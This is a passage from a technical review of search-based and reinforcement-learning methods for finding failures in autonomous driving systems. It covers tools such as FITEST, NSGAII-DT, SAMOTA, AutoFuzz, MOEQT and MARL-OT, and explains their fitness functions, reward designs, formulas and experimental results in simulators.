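*Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST to find conflicts between driving functions. FITEST extends MOSA by shrinking the population as the list of uncovered test objectives gets shorter, which saves simulations. The system under test, from the company IEE, combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Cruise control may command the car to accelerate to follow the vehicle in front while pedestrian protection commands it to brake, and a separate component must select which command to carry out.

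The search objectives combined rewards for exercising each branch of the deciding component, for coming close to a safety violation, and for creating situations in which one function's command dangerously overrode another's. The tests varied the positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and the density of fog.

IEE's engineers had already written rules for the conflicts they knew about in two versions of the system. FITEST found an average of 5.9 further conflicts in one version and 7.2 in the other, and the engineers confirmed these were real faults they had not known about. Searches using the combined objectives found more than twice as many conflicts as searches based only on code coverage or only on safety violations. This comparison is evidence for the choice of objectives more than for the algorithm itself.

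### Decision trees that narrow the search

Each Pylot run took Ul Haq and colleagues five to ten minutes, so a search of 1,000 tests would take between three and a half days and a week. Researchers reduce the number of simulations they need in two main ways. They can train a model to predict where failures are likely and run the next tests there, or they can use a model's predictions in place of some runs.

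NSGAII-DT, from 2018, uses a decision tree to choose where to search. After some generations of NSGA-II, it fits a tree to all the tests so far, just as OpenSBT does to summarise results. NSGA-II then continues inside the tree's boxes that contain many failures. NSGAII-DT fits a new tree to the enlarged set of tests and repeats the process.

The original study tested an emergency-braking system in the simulator Prescan. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* reports a replication in which two researchers who had not worked on that study tested an industrial valet-parking system in the same simulator. In the test scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car as the ego vehicle approaches a free space. The search varied the speeds of the vehicle and the pedestrian, and when the pedestrian starts moving.

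| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| System | Emergency braking | Valet parking |
| Fitness functions | 3 | 2 |
| Time per simulation | 1.2 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Time per search | 24 hours | At least 5 hours |
| Distinct failures, NSGA-II | 411 | 639 |
| Distinct failures, NSGAII-DT | 731 | 1,733 |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The replicators ran each algorithm ten times and confirmed the main result, that using the tree finds more failures in the same time. The size of the gain is less certain. Only about 950 simulations of 19 seconds fit into five hours, so 1,733 is probably a total over several runs, although the paper does not specify this.

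A bigger problem is that both studies counted two failures as distinct if they differed in at least one input value. A collision at 2 m/s and another at 2.01 m/s therefore counted as two failures. NSGAII-DT is designed to run more tests close to known failures, so this way of counting favours it.

The studies agreed less on the quality of the Pareto fronts. Hypervolume measures the area that a front dominates, up to a fixed reference point. NSGAII-DT had the higher hypervolume at first in both studies, but in the replication its lead disappeared by the end of the five hours. The original study also found that NSGAII-DT spread its results more evenly along the front, but the replication found almost no difference in evenness.

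The original fitness functions accepted runs where the pedestrian walked into the side of the car. The replicators corrected this flaw by measuring distance from the front of the car, so that the search moved towards collisions the system could have prevented.

### Curved boundaries with support vector machines

The boxes of a decision tree fit some failure regions badly. Under the braking assumptions used above, a car travelling at speed v cannot stop in time if the starting distance is less than

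0.9v + v²/16.

The limit is about 15 metres at 10 m/s and 43 metres at 20 m/s. A box for cars between 10 and 20 m/s has to reach up to 43 metres to include all these failures, so it also includes a car at 11 m/s and 40 metres, which needs less than half that distance to stop. More boxes would follow the curve more closely, but the tree needs more tests to place them.

For NSGA-II-SVM, Sorokin and Kerscher replaced the tree with a support vector machine, a classifier that can learn curved boundaries. It predicts that a test x will fail if

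Σ αᵢyᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b > 0,

where xᵢ is an earlier test and yᵢ is 1 if that test failed and −1 if it passed. Training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Earlier tests near x influence the prediction most, and γ determines how quickly their influence fades with distance.

After each round of NSGA-II, the tool trains the classifier on all the tests so far. It then draws random points from the search space until 30 fall inside the predicted failure region, and simulates those 30. The next round starts from the best tests so far. The simulator still determines every result, so a poor classifier wastes simulation runs but doesn't cause tests to be wrongly counted as failures.

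Sorokin and Kerscher compared three methods on a valet-parking system, running each one ten times with at least 1,000 tests per run. They used a stricter definition of "distinct": they divided the range of each of the two fitness values into 50 steps to form a grid, and counted only one failure per cell. On average, NSGA-II-SVM found 93 distinct failures, NSGAII-DT found 69 and random sampling found 28.

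Counting near-copies cannot explain the large gap to random sampling. But the grid puts two collisions with the same distance and speed in the same cell even if they have different causes. The advantage over the decision tree is uncertain for larger problems. Sorokin and Kerscher called the evaluation preliminary, and it covered only one system with three variables. They expected the classifier to be less useful for a system that rarely fails, because it would have few failures to learn from.

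### Predictions in place of simulations

A surrogate model is a cheap learned model that predicts the outcome of a run. SAMOTA, the tool that Ul Haq and colleagues built for Pylot, combines surrogates with many-objective search. For each requirement that no test has broken, it trains three kinds of model on all the simulated tests and combines their predictions, giving more weight to models with smaller training errors. With k models and errors e₁ to eₖ, the weight of model i is

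wᵢ = (Σe − eᵢ) / ((k − 1)Σe).

Suppose the three models have training errors of 1, 2 and 3, and predict that the car will pass a pedestrian at 2, 3 and 7 metres. Their weights are 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, so the combined prediction is 3.6 metres. The largest disagreement between any two models, here 5 metres, measures how uncertain the prediction is.

SAMOTA then runs a whole evolutionary search using these predictions, which takes very little time. For each requirement, it simulates only two tests, the one predicted to be most dangerous and the one whose prediction is most uncertain. The uncertain test may be harmless, but its result improves the models where their predictions are least certain. With six requirements, this phase needs at most 12 simulations.

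In the second phase, the tool searches promising areas more closely. It sorts the best tests so far into clusters and trains a separate model for each cluster. A single model for the whole search space would smooth over local details, and training one for each good test would take too long. The tool searches each cluster using that cluster's model, simulates the test with the best predicted result, and returns to the first phase with the new data.

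In 2022 experiments that took more than 300 hours of computing, SAMOTA found more violations than MOSA, FITEST and random search in the same time, and found them sooner. More recent results show that surrogates do not always help. The 2026 SimFusion experiments by Sorokin and colleagues included a simpler surrogate, which skipped a simulation if the predicted value was clearly on one side of the pass/fail boundary, even allowing for the model's usual error. The table gives each method's average number of confirmed failures and the share of failure groups it reached.

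| Scenario | Detailed simulator only | With surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking, 3 hours | 76 (60%) | 164 (11%) | 247 (94%) |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 129 (83%) | 88 (17%) | 177 (100%) |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 16 (77%) | 37 (55%) | 44 (88%) |

The search with the surrogate reached fewer groups of failures than a search without it in all three scenarios, and it also found fewer failures in the cut-in. One likely reason is that the search never checks areas where the surrogate confidently but wrongly predicts a pass. These results do not directly count against SAMOTA, which seeks out uncertain tests and simulates its best predictions.

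SimFusion's classifier has an easier task, since it predicts only whether a fast simulator and a detailed one will agree. The fast simulator is of little use for finding failures itself, and a search that used only the fast simulator found none in the cut-in scenario. It is mainly useful for ruling out harmless tests quickly, though it sometimes rules out dangerous ones too. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of tests that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the braking tests and 16% of the motorway tests failed in the detailed one.

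Results with surrogates also depend on details outside the algorithm. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* compares three years of competition results for ARIsTEO, a tool that searches on a learned approximation of the system. On one requirement for a line of five cars, ARIsTEO found a violation in all 50 searches in 2020 and in none in the next two years. The 2020 requirement had two cars swapped, which made it trivial to violate, and the 2020 simulation was too short.

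### Roads that evolve

Evolutionary search can work on anything a tool can recombine and change. *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022) presents AmbieGen, which evolves roads to test a lane-keeping system. It represents a road as a list of segments, each going straight or turning left or right, with its own length or angle.

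A Markov chain generates the first roads, so the type of each segment depends only on the one before. Humeniuk and colleagues set the probabilities so that long runs of straight segments are rare, because a straight road is unlikely to make the car leave its lane.

For crossover, AmbieGen cuts two roads at the same position and swaps the parts after the cut. Suppose the first road is "straight 20 m, left 40°, straight 10 m, right 60°" and the second is "right 30°, left 70°, straight 15 m". A cut after two segments produces "straight 20 m, left 40°, straight 15 m" and "right 30°, left 70°, straight 10 m, right 60°". Mutation swaps two segments, changes one value or shuffles several segments. The tool also limits the total length and rules out combinations that turn too sharply.

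NSGA-II then maximises two objectives. The first is how far the car strays from the lane centre, which AmbieGen estimates with a simplified model of the vehicle instead of the simulator. The second is how much a road differs from its parent, measured as the Jaccard distance:

1 − (segments in common) / (segments in both roads together).

If a parent road and its child share three segments and have five distinct segments in total, the distance between them is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Comparing a road only with its parent rewards change but does not prevent unrelated roads from being alike.

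AmbieGen found an average of 14 failures in two hours when the full system drove its roads in the simulator. It produced better tests than random search did with the same number of evaluations. Without the second objective, its roads were about as difficult but less varied. A later tool, RIGAA, adds reinforcement learning to create part of the first population.

### Other cars and whole scenes

AV-Fuzzer, from 2020, evolves the manoeuvres of the cars around the ego vehicle. Fuzzing is a software testing technique that repeatedly changes inputs to provoke errors, and here the inputs are the other cars' speeds and lane changes over time. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that AV-Fuzzer found a broader range of violations in Apollo than random fuzzing did. AV-Fuzzer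 changes only the traffic and checks only for collisions.

AutoFuzz can change much more of the scene. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021), in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles*, derived a grammar from the commands that CARLA accepts. The grammar lists what a scene may contain, such as weather, road friction, parked objects, vehicles and pedestrians, and the values allowed for each. Users can add conditions, for example a minimum gap to the car in front. These limits keep the tool from wasting simulations on scenes that the simulator would reject. The user still picks the route and the general situation.

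In one of its test scenarios, the ego vehicle follows another car towards a junction and is about to turn right. The leading car brakes suddenly for a pedestrian, and the ego vehicle hits the car. The collision depends on both the pedestrian and the leading car, so changing one value at random rarely produces it. A small change in the leading car's speed can also prevent the collision.

AutoFuzz therefore trains a neural network on earlier results to estimate the chance that a new test will cause a violation unlike those already found. It ranks the candidates by this estimate and keeps the top ones. For candidates with a lower estimate, it calculates which small changes would raise the estimate most, and applies them. If a change breaks a condition, the tool moves the values to the nearest permitted ones. For example, if the minimum gap were 10 metres, it would change a gap of 9.6 metres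 to 10.

Two violations count as different only if enough of their input values differ by more than a user-set threshold. This is stricter than the rule in the NSGAII-DT studies, but the number of unique violations depends on the threshold. Zhong and colleagues tested four driving systems in five scenarios and two simulators. On average, AutoFuzz found 10–39% more unique violations per scenario than the best competing method. The competing methods included adapted versions of NSGAII-DT and AV-Fuzzer, so AutoFuzz improved on other searches and not just on random tests. After Zhong and colleagues retrained one learned driving system on the violations, AutoFuzz found 75–100% fewer violations in it.

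Later tools keep the evolutionary loop but guide it differently. EpiTESTER (2024), reviewed in *From Research to Practice*, uses a neural network to identify which parts of a scene matter least. The search then changes only the other parts.

### Pairs of scenarios and changes

Yousefizadeh and colleagues introduced CoCoMagic in 2025 to compare two versions of the same driving system, since an update may fix one weakness and create another. In complicated traffic there is often no clear rule for what the car should have done, so the tool uses metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two runs. For example, the car should slow down if fog is added to a scene. The tool can check this without knowing the correct speed for either run.

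Suppose the old version slows from 14 to 10 m/s in the fog, while the new version slows only to 13.5 m/s. The scene is useful to the search because the versions differ in how far they break the relation. If neither version slowed, the scene would expose a fault in both but no difference between them. Testing each version separately for its worst failures could therefore miss the scenes that matter most for an update.

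CoCoMagic evolves two populations together. One contains scenarios, and the other contains changes to them, such as adding fog, inserting a pedestrian or speeding up another car. Neither a scenario nor a change has a fitness value alone, so the tool pairs each scenario with selected changes and runs the pairs on both versions of the driving system. Crossover and mutation alter only the weather, the objects and the other road users, not the ego vehicle or its route. Splitting the problem makes the search space for each population smaller.

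To keep the results realistic, CoCoMagic starts from scenes that the system encountered in earlier runs and lowers the fitness of tests that stray too far from them. This makes the failures more relevant, but the search is less likely to find dangers unlike anything in those runs. CoCoMagic then fits simple if-then rules to the results to show engineers the conditions under which the two versions behave differently.

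In tests with InterFuser, an end-to-end driving system, CoCoMagic found more distinct and severe differences between versions than the simpler search methods it was compared with. The practitioners at a car company who assessed it for *From Research to Practice* thought it could support regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken what used to work. This was initial feedback, and they had not tried the tool on their own system.

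## Reinforcement learning: changing the traffic while the test runs

An evolutionary algorithm usually fixes a whole test before the simulation starts and scores it afterwards. Suppose a test makes the car ahead of the ego vehicle brake hard after four seconds. If the ego vehicle has dropped back to 60 metres behind by then, the braking is harmless, and the algorithm can correct the timing only in a later test. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the lead car's next move at every step of the simulation. It receives the current positions and speeds, so it can delay the braking until the ego vehicle is close.

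A written scenario can also react, like the cut-in triggered by a 30-metre gap, but an engineer has to choose the trigger. The agent learns from earlier runs when to act. Some evolutionary tools also leave part of the test to be decided during the run. In *DynNPC* (2024), a genetic algorithm sets only each car's starting position, speed and driving strategy, and the tool plans the cars' paths as the test runs.

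Long sequences of moves are hard to evolve. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 40 steps per test and five actions at each step: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. That gives 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷, possible sequences. Crossover can join the first half of one sequence to the second half of another, but that second half may have been dangerous only because of where its original first half had put the cars.

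### The elements of the problem

In the simplest case, the ego vehicle follows another car along a motorway, and the agent drives the car in front.

| Element | Meaning | Following-car test |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | What the agent observes at a step | The gap and both cars' speeds |
| Action, a | What the agent can do next | Brake, hold speed or accelerate |
| Reward, r | A number the agent receives after each action | Higher when the gap is too short for the speeds |
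| Policy, π | The probability of each action in each state | Brake with 90% probability if the gap is under 15 m |
| Discount factor, γ | How much later rewards count, from 0 to 1 | With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps later counts as 0.59 |

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

This formulation, a Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. That is only roughly true here, because the ego vehicle's tracking software stores information from earlier camera frames that the agent cannot access. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the process in which the agent observes only part of the state.

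### One Q-learning update

Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. It stores the estimates, called Q-values, in a table. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, give the rule for updating an entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

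Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available in that state, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose the gap is 20 metres, and the table gives braking in this state a value of 0.40. The agent brakes and receives a reward of 0.30. In the new state, with a gap of 15 metres, the best action has a value of 0.80. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is

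0.40 + 0.1 × (0.30 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.40) = 0.462.

Even with no immediate reward, the estimate would have risen to 0.432, because braking led to a more promising state. Over many runs, such updates pass credit for a collision back to the earlier moves that set it up.

The agent also has to try actions that look poor, because its first Q-value estimates are arbitrary. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it picks a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value otherwise. Testers usually start with ε = 1 and lower it as the agent learns.

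### From a table to a neural network

Gaps and speeds are continuous, so the tester has to round them to store them in a table. If the tester rounds the gap to one of 80 values and the two speeds to 36 and 30 values, the following-car test has 86,400 states. With three actions per state, the table has 259,200 entries, and the agent has to visit each one several times. MORLOT, a tool that combines Q-learning with many-objective search, describes the scene with 19 variables and has 17 actions. Even with only two values per variable, a full table would have 8.9 million entries.

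Coarser rounding shrinks the table but puts different situations into the same entry. If every gap from 10 to 20 metres counts as one state, the agent cannot learn that braking works at 11 metres and fails at 19.

A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns a Q-value for each action. Experience at a gap of 14.6 metres also changes the estimate at 14.7, even if the agent has never encountered that gap. To keep the training stable, DQN stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. It also computes its targets with a copy of the network that it updates only occasionally, because otherwise each update would shift the target for the next one.

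DQN still needs a short list of actions because it compares the values of all of them. A tester who wants the agent to brake at any rate between 0 and 8 m/s² can use a policy-based method, which adjusts the policy directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) lists difficulty with continuous actions as the main weakness of value-based methods such as Q-learning.

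### Rewarding closeness to a collision

DeepCollision, a 2022 tool by Lu and colleagues, uses DQN to change the ego vehicle's surroundings until it collides. It rewards closeness to a collision. *Dynasto* has a reward of the same type,

r = (d_safe − d) / d_safe if d < d_safe, and 0 otherwise,

where d is the current distance between the cars. For two cars in one lane, the safe distance is

d_safe = (v² − u²) / 2b + vτ + 5 metres,

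where v is the speed of the car behind, u the speed of the car in front, b the rate at which both can brake, and τ the reaction time. DeepCollision sets τ to zero for an automated driver, while *Dynasto* allows 0.2 seconds.

The cut-in from the discussion of fitness functions shows how this reward behaves. The ego vehicle approached at 16 m/s, the other car drove at a steady 8 m/s, and the ego vehicle began to brake after one second. With b = 5 m/s² and τ = 0, the rewards are:

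| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Safe distance (m) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24.2 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 12 | 24.2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 6 | 13.0 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.0 | 0.20 |

The reward falls in the last second although the gap is still shrinking, because the ego vehicle has slowed down.

Because the agent collects this reward at every step, it may learn to stay close without causing a crash. At equal speeds and a gap of 3 metres, it receives 0.4 per step, or 16 over 40 steps before discounting. A collision ends the run and any further reward, so the tool needs a separate bonus for collisions.

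A bonus for every collision creates another problem, since the agent can get it most easily by swerving into the ego vehicle. Humeniuk and colleagues therefore give a bonus of 30 only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. Otherwise they deduct a fifth of the shortfall in metres from the agent's reward, so it loses 3.5 for cutting in at 10 metres when 27.4 were necessary. This penalty is mild, because ten steps at a reward of 0.5 would more than make up for it, but the bonus makes a valid collision much more attractive.

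### Two requirements at once

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Critical Scenario Generation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MOEQT to make the car violate two requirements in one run: it must not collide, and it must finish its route in time. These requirements interact because a car that waits for every gap avoids collisions but arrives late.

MOEQT gives the agent a separate reward for each requirement. The collision reward is 1 for a collision and otherwise grows as the time to collision falls, in proportion to

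1 / (1 + log(time to collision + 1)).

The route reward is higher when the car completes less of its route. But the reward is zero if the car never moves, so the agent gains nothing by blocking the car in at the start.

Combining the two rewards into a fixed sum would require choosing one set of weights. MOEQT instead uses Envelope Q-learning, in which the network takes the weights as an input and trains on many weightings. A single network thus learns which action is best for different balances between collisions and delay.

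The system under test was InterFuser, running in CARLA. In each of six steps, the agent added one vehicle or pedestrian near the ego vehicle, choosing from 36 options, and the simulator then drove the new vehicles. The agent observed only the ego vehicle's position and motion, not the traffic it had already placed, so it could learn about that traffic only from how the ego vehicle reacted.

Wu and colleagues trained the agent for 1,200 runs and then tested it for 100 runs on each of six roads. They compared it with random choices from the same options and with a DQN agent whose reward was the equally weighted sum of the two rewards. The table gives the number of runs, out of 100, that broke both requirements.

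| Road | Random | Single summed reward | MOEQT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

MOEQT's lead over random choice was statistically significant on roads 1, 2 and 4. On the other three roads, which have more complicated layouts, InterFuser drove more cautiously and rarely collided. The comparison leaves out MOEQT's 1,200 training runs, which are worthwhile only if the tester uses the trained agent many times.

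The agent with the summed reward never caused a collision on any road. On road 4 it made the car late in 99 of 100 runs, so it had apparently learned to delay the car and ignore the harder goal. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the fixed weights.

Their later, larger version of the study weakens that explanation. It compared multi-objective and single-reward agents on ten pairs of objectives, which also covered distance and jerk (sudden changes in acceleration). Across all pairs, both kinds of agent caused collisions about equally often. For the original pair, time to collision and route completion, collision counts did not differ significantly either. The single-reward agents caused more severe violations. The multi-objective agents broke both requirements at once slightly more often and produced clearly more varied traffic, which is now the better reason to use them.

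### Rewarding likely disturbances

A collision reward treats a crash after ordinary braking and a crash after a bizarre series of swerves as equally good. Adaptive stress testing also rewards the agent for disturbances that are likely in real traffic. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, such as how hard the car in front brakes, the total reward is

R = Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ) − c,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability of that disturbance in the current state. The penalty c is zero if the run ends in a failure and very large if it does not. Tools often make c grow with the distance still left between the cars, so that near misses guide the agent.

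The logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum, so without discounting, the failing run with the highest total is the most probable failing sequence. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the car in front either after one emergency stop, with a probability of 0.001, or after two successive moderate braking actions, each with a probability of 0.05. Leaving out the other steps, the emergency stop scores log 0.001 = −6.9 and the two moderate actions score 2 × log 0.05 = −6.0, so the agent learns to choose the moderate actions. Their joint probability is 0.0025, two and a half times that of the emergency stop.

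According to Wu and colleagues, Koren and colleagues extended the method with reinforcement learning to look for collisions of automated vehicles. The method's goal is what Corso and colleagues call finding the most likely failure. An engineer may want to repair that failure first, but it gives little information about the total risk. For example, a system could have one failure with a probability of 0.0025 and a thousand others with a probability of 0.0001 each, which together would be 40 times as likely.

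The result also depends on the traffic model that supplies the probabilities. If the model makes moderate braking half as common, at 0.025 per action, the joint probability falls to 0.0006 and the emergency stop becomes the preferred failure.

Guo and colleagues control the other car's behaviour without a traffic model. Their tool, ExamPPO, has a setting α between 0 and π/2, and the main part of the reward is

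sin(α) × obstruction + cos(α) × efficient driving,

with further terms for collisions and breaches of driving norms. At α = 0, the other car gains nothing from getting in the ego vehicle's way, and at π/2 it gains nothing from its own progress. One trained agent covers the whole range because α is also part of what it observes. A tester can raise α gradually to find out how much obstruction a system can handle, although a given value does not correspond to any known frequency on the road.

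### From dangerous moments to a crash rate

Almost every second of ordinary driving is harmless, so an agent that learns from natural traffic spends most of its training on steps that have nothing to do with crashes. If a crash follows a risky decision 100 steps later, a discount factor of γ = 0.9 reduces a crash reward of 1 to only about 0.00003 at the moment of that decision.

Dense reinforcement learning, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, removes the steps that are not safety-critical from the training data and joins the rest. If only three of those 100 steps were critical, the same reward would be worth 0.73 at the moment of the decision. The simulator still has to run the harmless steps, but the agent does not learn from them.

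The trained agent makes dangerous behaviour far more common than it is on the road. The method corrects for this with importance sampling, the technique that scenario-based testers use when they oversample short gaps. Here the correction covers every decision in a run:

crash rate ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = Π p(aₜ | sₜ) / q(aₜ | sₜ).

The sum covers the runs that ended in a crash, and N is the total number of runs. For each action, p is its probability in natural traffic and q is the agent's probability of choosing it. When the agent leaves the traffic alone, p equals q, so the step does not change the weight.

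Suppose drivers cut in at a certain moment once in 10,000 times, while the agent does so once in ten. Each crash after such a cut-in has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001. If 20 of 1,000 runs end in such a crash, the estimated rate is 20 × 0.001 / 1,000, or 20 crashes per million runs. In natural traffic, it would take an average of 50,000 runs to see one.

If the agent never tries a particular manoeuvre that causes crashes, the sum omits those crashes, however common they are on the road, and the estimate can be wrong without warning. The agent therefore has to keep some probability of taking every dangerous action that real drivers take. Liang and Zheng (2025), in *MARL-OT*, also object that the method needs a lot of computing power and long training.

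### Several cars acting together

One badly behaved car may not be enough to make a good driving system fail. If a car cuts in from the right, the ego vehicle can move left to avoid it, unless a second car is already there. MARL-OT trains several agents together, each controlling one car, to create such situations.

The agents learn in a simple environment without roads, where cars move freely on a plane. They receive rewards first for approaching a stand-in for the ego vehicle, then for surrounding it, while the stand-in learns to escape. Training takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. In the actual test, the tool converts the agents' movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking and changing lanes.

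The agents bring the cars into position, and once a car comes within 3.5 metres of the ego vehicle, hand-written rules control it. For example, a car in the next lane and slightly ahead moves in front of the ego vehicle and then slows down, brakes or changes lanes, with equal probability. Liang and Zheng call this step rule-based fuzzing. Its patterns come from studies of what drivers did before real crashes.

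Liang and Zheng tested two driving systems in the MetaDrive simulator with three surrounding cars. Each method had 200 runs per road type, repeated five times. The table gives the share of runs with a safety violation for a rule-based driving system on four-lane roads.

| Road | Random | Genetic algorithm | Independent agents | MARL-OT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.2% | 10.1% |
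| T-junction | 2.4% | 2.9% | 4.7% | 11.1% |
| Crossroads | 1.7% | 1.8% | 8.2% | 9.3% |
| Merging lanes | 5.4% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 11.1% |

The improvement of "up to 136.2%" over independent agents comes from the T-junction. Cooperation made almost no difference where lanes merged, probably because the road layout already brings the cars close together.

These results are weak evidence against evolutionary search. The genetic algorithm's fitness function assigned a value of 20 when a violation occurred and apparently did not measure near misses. On the straight road, almost no random test failed, so the algorithm had almost no basis for selecting one test over another. The cause of the gain over independent agents is also unclear. Those agents used the same conversion into manoeuvres, but they do not seem to have had the hand-written patterns, and no experiment ran the patterns without the trained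 agents. MARL-OT's agents are never trained against the real driving system, so the method's information about what makes a driver fail comes mainly from the patterns.

### Agents and genetic algorithms combined

An agent can also help before the run starts. *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023) describes RIGAA, which builds roads to test lane keeping. The agent adds one segment at a time, and its finished roads make up part of a genetic algorithm's first population. Each road stays fixed while the car drives along it.

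Training such an agent in a full simulator would take far too long, because each road takes tens of seconds or more to simulate. RIGAA instead trains it on an estimate of road difficulty that is quick to compute. The estimate only has to be good enough for the agent's roads to be harder than random ones, since the genetic algorithm improves them afterwards. The tester can train the agent once and use it for many searches.

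In BeamNG, RIGAA's test suites were 12.26% more effective than those of NSGA-II with a random start. RIGAA found 23.6% more failures than AmbieGen, the same group's earlier tool, and 83.2% more than Frenetic, another road generator. An outside comparison, the *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track*, measured how many kinds of road each tool covered. CRAG ranked first, followed by RIGAA and WOGAN.

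*Dynasto* reverses the order. A DQN agent first learns to cause valid collisions from a narrow range of starting positions. A genetic algorithm then searches a much wider range of starting positions, lanes and speeds, replaying the agent's recorded actions in each test. The ego vehicle still reacts during the replay, but the other car can no longer adapt to it.

In HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, this method found 60–70% more valid failures than the agent alone with the same evaluation budget. It also found about 20% more groups of similar failures than running the agent and the genetic algorithm in parallel. Humeniuk and colleagues sorted roughly 200 different failures per driving system into about 12 patterns. The tests had only two cars on a two-lane motorway, so it is unclear how well the replay would work in dense traffic, where a different start can change what many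 other drivers do.

### When the driving system has learned too

Reinforcement learning can also produce the driving system under test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026) trained an emergency collision-avoidance system on race-car overtaking. One version did 50% better than their baseline in head-on encounters. Unlike a testing agent, which is rewarded for causing collisions, this system is rewarded for avoiding them.

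Any kind of tester can work with any kind of driving system. MOEQT's agent learned by reinforcement learning, but InterFuser, the driving system it tested, did not. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) covers the opposite case, using search to look for faults in a trained agent. Normally, only the tester learns during a test. If the driving system also learned from each collision, the results would describe a system that kept changing.

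In MARL-OT's experiments, a rule-based driver had fewer violations than one trained by reinforcement learning on all seven road types, with two, three and four lanes. At two-lane T-junctions, the violation rate was 27.3% for the rule-based driver and 45.7% for the trained one. Liang and Zheng suggest that the trained driver had not met such difficult traffic in training. An older experiment, in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), had the opposite result. Trained adversaries in the racing simulator TORCS took longer to hit a driver trained by reinforcement learning than to hit one that planned its path with a model of the car's motion.

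## Does reinforcement learning find more failures than random testing?

Testing with a trained agent takes more work than random testing, because someone has to design the agent's reward and the agent uses part of its test budget to learn. The extra work is worthwhile only if the agent finds more failures than random actions do. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) reported a large advantage for MORLOT, which combines Q-learning with many-objective search. Giamattei and colleagues, who knew of no earlier replication in this field, repeated the experiment in 2024 and found no advantage.

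### How MORLOT picks an action

MORLOT tests the same six kinds of requirement as SAMOTA in a single search, from lane keeping to avoiding fixed objects such as traffic signs. Ul Haq and colleagues did not want to divide the search time equally among the six, because time spent on a requirement the system never breaks would be wasted.

The tool keeps a separate Q-table for each of the six requirements and updates all of them after every step. To choose the next action, it picks the requirement that had the highest reward at the previous step, among those no test has broken so far, and takes the best action from that requirement's table. All of its actions are random at first, and a tenth are random after 48 minutes.

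For every requirement except traffic lights, the reward is

r = 1/d if d > 0, and 1,000,000 otherwise,

where d measures how far the car is from breaking the requirement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose d is 0.1 for the vehicle in front and 0.2 for the pedestrian. The rewards are 10 and 5, so the agent uses the vehicle table. After a collision with the vehicle, MORLOT crosses that requirement off and the agent can turn to the pedestrian. Traffic lights have no distance, so the agent receives a reward only if the car runs a red light.

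MORLOT searches for a violation of each requirement separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes it as a method for independent requirements. The paper's own method searches for runs that violate two requirements at once.

Of the agent's 17 actions, four change the throttle or steering of the car in front, six change the weather or light, six change the pedestrian's speed or direction, and one does nothing. Each change is small to keep the movements physically possible. For example, a steering action changes the steering by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

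### The original result

Ul Haq and colleagues tested TransFuser, an end-to-end network that drives using a front camera and lidar. It was then the highest-ranked publicly available driving system on CARLA's leaderboard. They tested it on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, in a simulated town that was not used in its training. Each road had one car 10 metres ahead and a pedestrian on the footpath.

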